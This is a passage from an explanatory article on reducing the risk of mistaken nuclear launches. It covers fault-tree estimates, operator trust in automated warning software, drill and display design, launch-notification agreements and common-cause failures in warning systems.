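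The Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, may give Russia's leaders another reason to wait, because it would allow retaliation after they had died. Western analysts disagree about how fully the Soviet Union put it into service. An officer in a bunker would make the final check, and might know only that sensors had registered an explosion and that the links to headquarters had failed.

### Moving submarines and lowering alert levels

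Barrett and colleagues used their fault-tree model to estimate the effect of two other measures. In the first, a country keeps its missile submarines so far from the other country's coast that their missiles would take as long to arrive as land-based ones. In the second, which Podvig suggested, a country secretly takes its forces off alert half the time, so an attacker could never know when to strike.

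| Measure | Median yearly chance of a mistaken launch | The same, if leaders never believe an alarm in quiet times |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| One country moves its submarines | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Both countries move their submarines | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| One country lowers its alert level half of the time | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Both countries lower their alert levels half of the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |

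The results for lower alert levels follow mostly from the model's assumption that no false alarm leads to a launch while forces are off alert. The submarine results are more informative because they come from the extra minutes officers would have to resolve an alarm.

Each country would have to believe that the other's submarines had moved, but proving a submarine's position weakens its main protection, which is that nobody can find it. The submarines could also sail back during a crisis, when the extra minutes would be most useful. Lower alert levels are also hard to verify, and critics argue that some forms of them would make a crisis less stable.

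Reducing the number of false alarms lowered the modelled risk by a smaller proportion. The model uses the number of serious alarms that officers have already stopped to estimate the chance that one will reach national leaders, so a smaller number gives a higher estimate. The higher estimate results from the statistical method and does not mean that having fewer false alarms would make one more likely to reach leaders.

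### Evidence that stays separate

Falcone and colleagues imagine a sergeant at Buckley in 2028 who has always checked warnings against his sensor's settings and raw output. New machine-learning software has made the raw data inaccessible, and he has less than two minutes to report. Falcone and colleagues expect operators who are further from a machine's data to overestimate its accuracy more, partly because it so often correctly reports "no attack". A program that assesses the situation once a minute and raises two false alarms in a year without an attack is right 99.9996 per cent of the time, even though every attack it reports is false.

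Showing raw data beside the computer's assessment would let operators keep making the comparison that exposed the false messages of June 1980. Operators would need training to interpret the sensor data, and the display would have to be quick to read. It might show the infrared image, the calculated track and a list of sensors that should have detected the missile by now but have not.

Separate communication paths help catch a false warning only if they carry separately produced information. Sending the same message over two networks protects against a cut cable but not against an error in the message. Voice reports from sensor crews are better evidence, provided the crews report what their own equipment shows and not what headquarters has sent them. In the SI 534-16 glossary quoted by Hayes, "Voice Tell" is a fallback for when data lines or central computers are inoperative. In June 1980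 the computers were running but giving wrong information, so a rule that applies only during a breakdown would not have prompted a call. Officers also need to telephone when the computers seem to be working.

Analysts could also use intelligence to estimate the chance of an attack that day and record the estimate at the start of each shift, before any alarm. If an alarm then sounded, officers would combine the estimate with the sensor evidence. Anyone who wanted to raise the estimate would have to cite new intelligence that did not come from the alarm. This would make it harder to count the alarm twice, once in the estimate and again as sensor evidence.

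The written estimates would also give analysts a record to check. An office that put the daily chance of an attack at 1 in 300 for three years would be predicting a 97 per cent chance of at least one attack in that time. If none came, its estimates were probably too high. Recording estimates helps analysts see such errors but does not correct them. An estimate can still be wrong in the way RYAN's reports were, or out of date within hours.

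The experiment by Swaroop and colleagues offers some support for committing to a judgement before seeing the machine's advice, because people under time pressure who did so followed less of the bad advice. However, they were solving the same puzzle as the machine, whereas the analysts would be judging an adversary's intentions. Answering first also took longer. A nuclear-warning centre could avoid that delay by recording its judgement hours earlier, but a Patriot crew with one minute to identify an aircraft could not.

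### Drills, displays and permission to doubt

The *Bolt Out of the Blue* article recommended training nuclear crews for surprise attacks. McDonnell has no objection in principle, but warns that such training could bias procedures towards launching. Adding false alarms to the drills would counteract this, but the right mix of false alarms and attacks is hard to choose. A realistic mix would contain almost no attacks, and the rare-target experiments suggest that crews would then become worse at recognising an attack, while a mix with many attacks would teach them that alarms are usually real.

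Instructors could reduce the problem by grading how crews check a warning as well as what they conclude. A crew that guessed correctly without telephoning the radar site would fail. Instructors would also have to vary the scenarios so that crews did not just learn a script.

Drills can cause false alarms. Airports insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage to keep screeners alert, but doing the same on a live missile-warning display could cause another alarm like those of January 1978 and November 1979. Realistic drills therefore need separate equipment. Voice reports in theatre warning have a simpler safeguard under SI 534-16, in which the speaker begins by saying "exercise" three times.

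A better display would separate the sensor evidence from the prior probability of an attack. It could show that the signal is 137 times more probable with an attack than without one, instead of reporting a 31 per cent chance of attack, and let officers apply the recorded prior themselves. It could also show how often each label has been right, with a warning where the record is as short as that of the Patriot units in 2003.

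Some of the necessary records probably exist. Hayes notes that Strategic Command evaluates theatre warnings on ten measures, although these are withheld from the released instruction. Officers would probably respond to a displayed record, as the West Point cadets did to a claim of extensive testing, so an outdated or flattering record could do harm.

People who suspect an error also need to be able to report it safely. The theatre-warning rules in SI 534-16 treat withholding a report as a worse error than making a false one. In nuclear warning, the same incentives would encourage operators to pass every doubtful alarm upwards and leave others to question it.

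One solution is for operators to report separately what the sensor shows and how far they believe it. In Falcone and colleagues' scenario, the sergeant can report at once and correct himself later because the response is delayed. With separate reports, commanders could protect anyone who reports a reasoned doubt, even if the attack turns out to be real, without excusing an operator who withholds the warning. Simply telling operators that they must account for their decisions would probably add little, judging by the experiment with professional pilots.

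### What governments tell each other

Launch notification helps warning crews recognise alarms caused by real but harmless rockets. One state tells another what it will launch, when, from where and in which direction, so that the crew can match a detection to the notice. Several arrangements were still operating in August 2026, according to nonproliferation.eu's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026). The table also includes New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons.

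| Arrangement | Participants | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch notification agreement of 1988 | United States and Russia | Operating |
| Bilateral launch notification | Russia and China | Operating |
| Bilateral launch notification | India and Pakistan | Operating |
| Hague Code of Conduct | 145 states, not including China | Operating, with no clear deadline for notices |
| New START | United States and Russia | Expired on 5 February |

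Advance notices of missile tests can vary widely. On 6 July 2026, for example, China fired a missile with a dummy warhead from a submarine into the Pacific. Its defence ministry called the advance notice a sign of openness, according to Global Times' *China's advance notification of submarine missile launch test shows openness, transparency* (2026). American officials complained that the notice came only a few hours before the launch and lacked detail, as AsiaOne's *US criticises China for short notice ahead of missile test* (2026) reports.

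Five weeks later, 41 governments called for at least 24 hours' notice of launches of long-range land-based missiles, submarine missiles and space rockets. Their *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), published by the Finnish Foreign Ministry, argues that this would not constrain any country's military development. China's ambassador rejected the appeal as "political". Russia's foreign ministry also dismissed it, but said that Russia and the United States already notify each other, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026).

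A 24-hour notice deadline would not have prevented the Norwegian alarm of 1995, since Norway had given far more notice than that. Its research rocket would also have fallen outside the three categories in the 2026 appeal, because it was neither a military missile nor a rocket for putting spacecraft into orbit. Notice given a month ahead is less useful if it stays in a foreign ministry than notice that reaches the crew a few hours before launch.

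Sharing live warning data would help with false alarms not caused by a rocket launch. The United States and Russia agreed in 2000 to build a joint centre for this in Moscow but never opened it. Barrett, writing when Russia had only one working early-warning satellite, suggested reopening talks on a joint centre or letting Russia put launch sensors on or near American missile silos. During the 1983 false alarm, such sensors could have shown Soviet officers that no missile had left Malmstrom Air Force Base.

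The value of a silent silo sensor depends on whether its owner trusts it. Suppose that, in the crisis month of the worked example, the sensor always stays silent when there is no launch. If an attacker could silence it in only 1 attack in 100, silence would reduce the probability of attack from 31 to about 0.5 per cent. If officers thought an attacker could silence it in half of attacks, silence would reduce the probability only to 19 per cent. Silo sensors would also give no information about submarine launches.

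A hotline, such as the one Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, has a similar weakness. An attacker and an innocent government would both deny attacking, so a denial alone is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to one. If the caller says the launch is a test and gives the launch site and expected impact point, radar can check those details. A 1971 agreement with no expiry date also commits the two countries to tell each other immediately if their warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference, where this could create a risk of nuclear war. There might be time for such a call if the warning is of land-based missiles, but probably not if it is of missiles fired from a nearby submarine.

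New START had provided some reassurance about interference with satellites. Now that the treaty has expired, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* warns, analysts who see a warning satellite blinded could suspect that an attack is under way. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the treaty ended before the United States had answered Russia's offer to keep observing its main limits informally.

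Hayes proposes that nuclear-armed states also share their warning procedures. If an adversary's officers knew that a command aircraft takes off as a routine precaution, they would have less reason to treat the take-off as preparation for war. Hayes argues that these states lack a common vocabulary, and even the definition of strategic warning in SI 534-16 can confuse. It covers notice of an imminent attack received minutes, hours, days or longer beforehand, so the term could describe a radar detection or a political forecast.

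Nobody has tested the proposal, and a government that revealed how much sensor coverage it requires, or what makes it dismiss a report, would help an attacker decide what to blind or imitate. States could share definitions and the meaning of visible precautions while keeping detection thresholds secret. Hayes goes further and calls sharing procedures a minimum step towards meeting a duty under the laws of armed conflict, though governments may well dispute that legal claim.

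The leaders of the United States, Russia and China discussed nuclear risks together in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The Associated Press article *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) describes the resulting agreements as modest. Procedures and launch notices might be easier subjects for further talks than warhead limits, which China has little reason to accept while its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two countries.

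### When more checks do not help

Falcone and colleagues compare nuclear safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, a common image in accident research. Each slice has holes, and an error gets through only where the holes line up. They argue that launch under attack helps line up the holes, because the need to act quickly encourages people to trust the first warning.

A shared cause can make separate warning channels fail together. Suppose each of three channels wrongly confirms 1 in 100 false alarms. If their errors are independent, all three will wrongly confirm about one false alarm in a million. But if a common fault makes them all wrongly confirm 1 in 1,000, adding more channels that share the fault can't bring the combined rate below that. Finding and removing the fault would then prevent far more wrong confirmations than adding a fourth channel.

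American warning systems have several possible common causes of failure. According to Hayes, two fixed ground stations can process satellite data at the same time, with one in charge and the other as backup. This protects against a fire at one station, but if both ran the same faulty program, they would release the same false report. Buildings can also be a common cause. Strategic Command's old headquarters in Nebraska needed all three chillers to keep its computers running, and two burst pipes in the winter of 2010–11 caused significant outages. The command moved into a new centre in 2018, and in March 2019 a flood covered much of the base.

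Human behaviour can undermine redundancy even when the equipment works. Suppose one careful officer catches 90 per cent of false alarms. Two equally careful officers who judge independently would miss only 1 per cent. But if each relaxes because the other is there and catches only 60 per cent, together they miss 16 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the one careful officer. Adding the second officer helps only if each still catches more than about 68 per cent.

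In a long chain of command, people have many opportunities to rely on someone else to check a warning. A sensor crew may pass on a doubtful report because NORAD will examine it, while a president may assume that NORAD has already removed the doubtful ones. On an emergency call where advisers speak only when asked, others may take their silence as agreement.

Giving people different things to check makes it harder for them to rely on each other. One officer could telephone the radar site while another compares the track with launch notices, and each would report their findings before hearing the commander's opinion. SI 534-16 also mentions "walkers". Hayes thinks these are probably staff who move between consoles to compare information and notice discrepancies. They can catch a conflict that nobody at a single screen would see. These measures require enough people on every shift, including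 the many quiet shifts, and a small air-defence crew may have nobody to spare.
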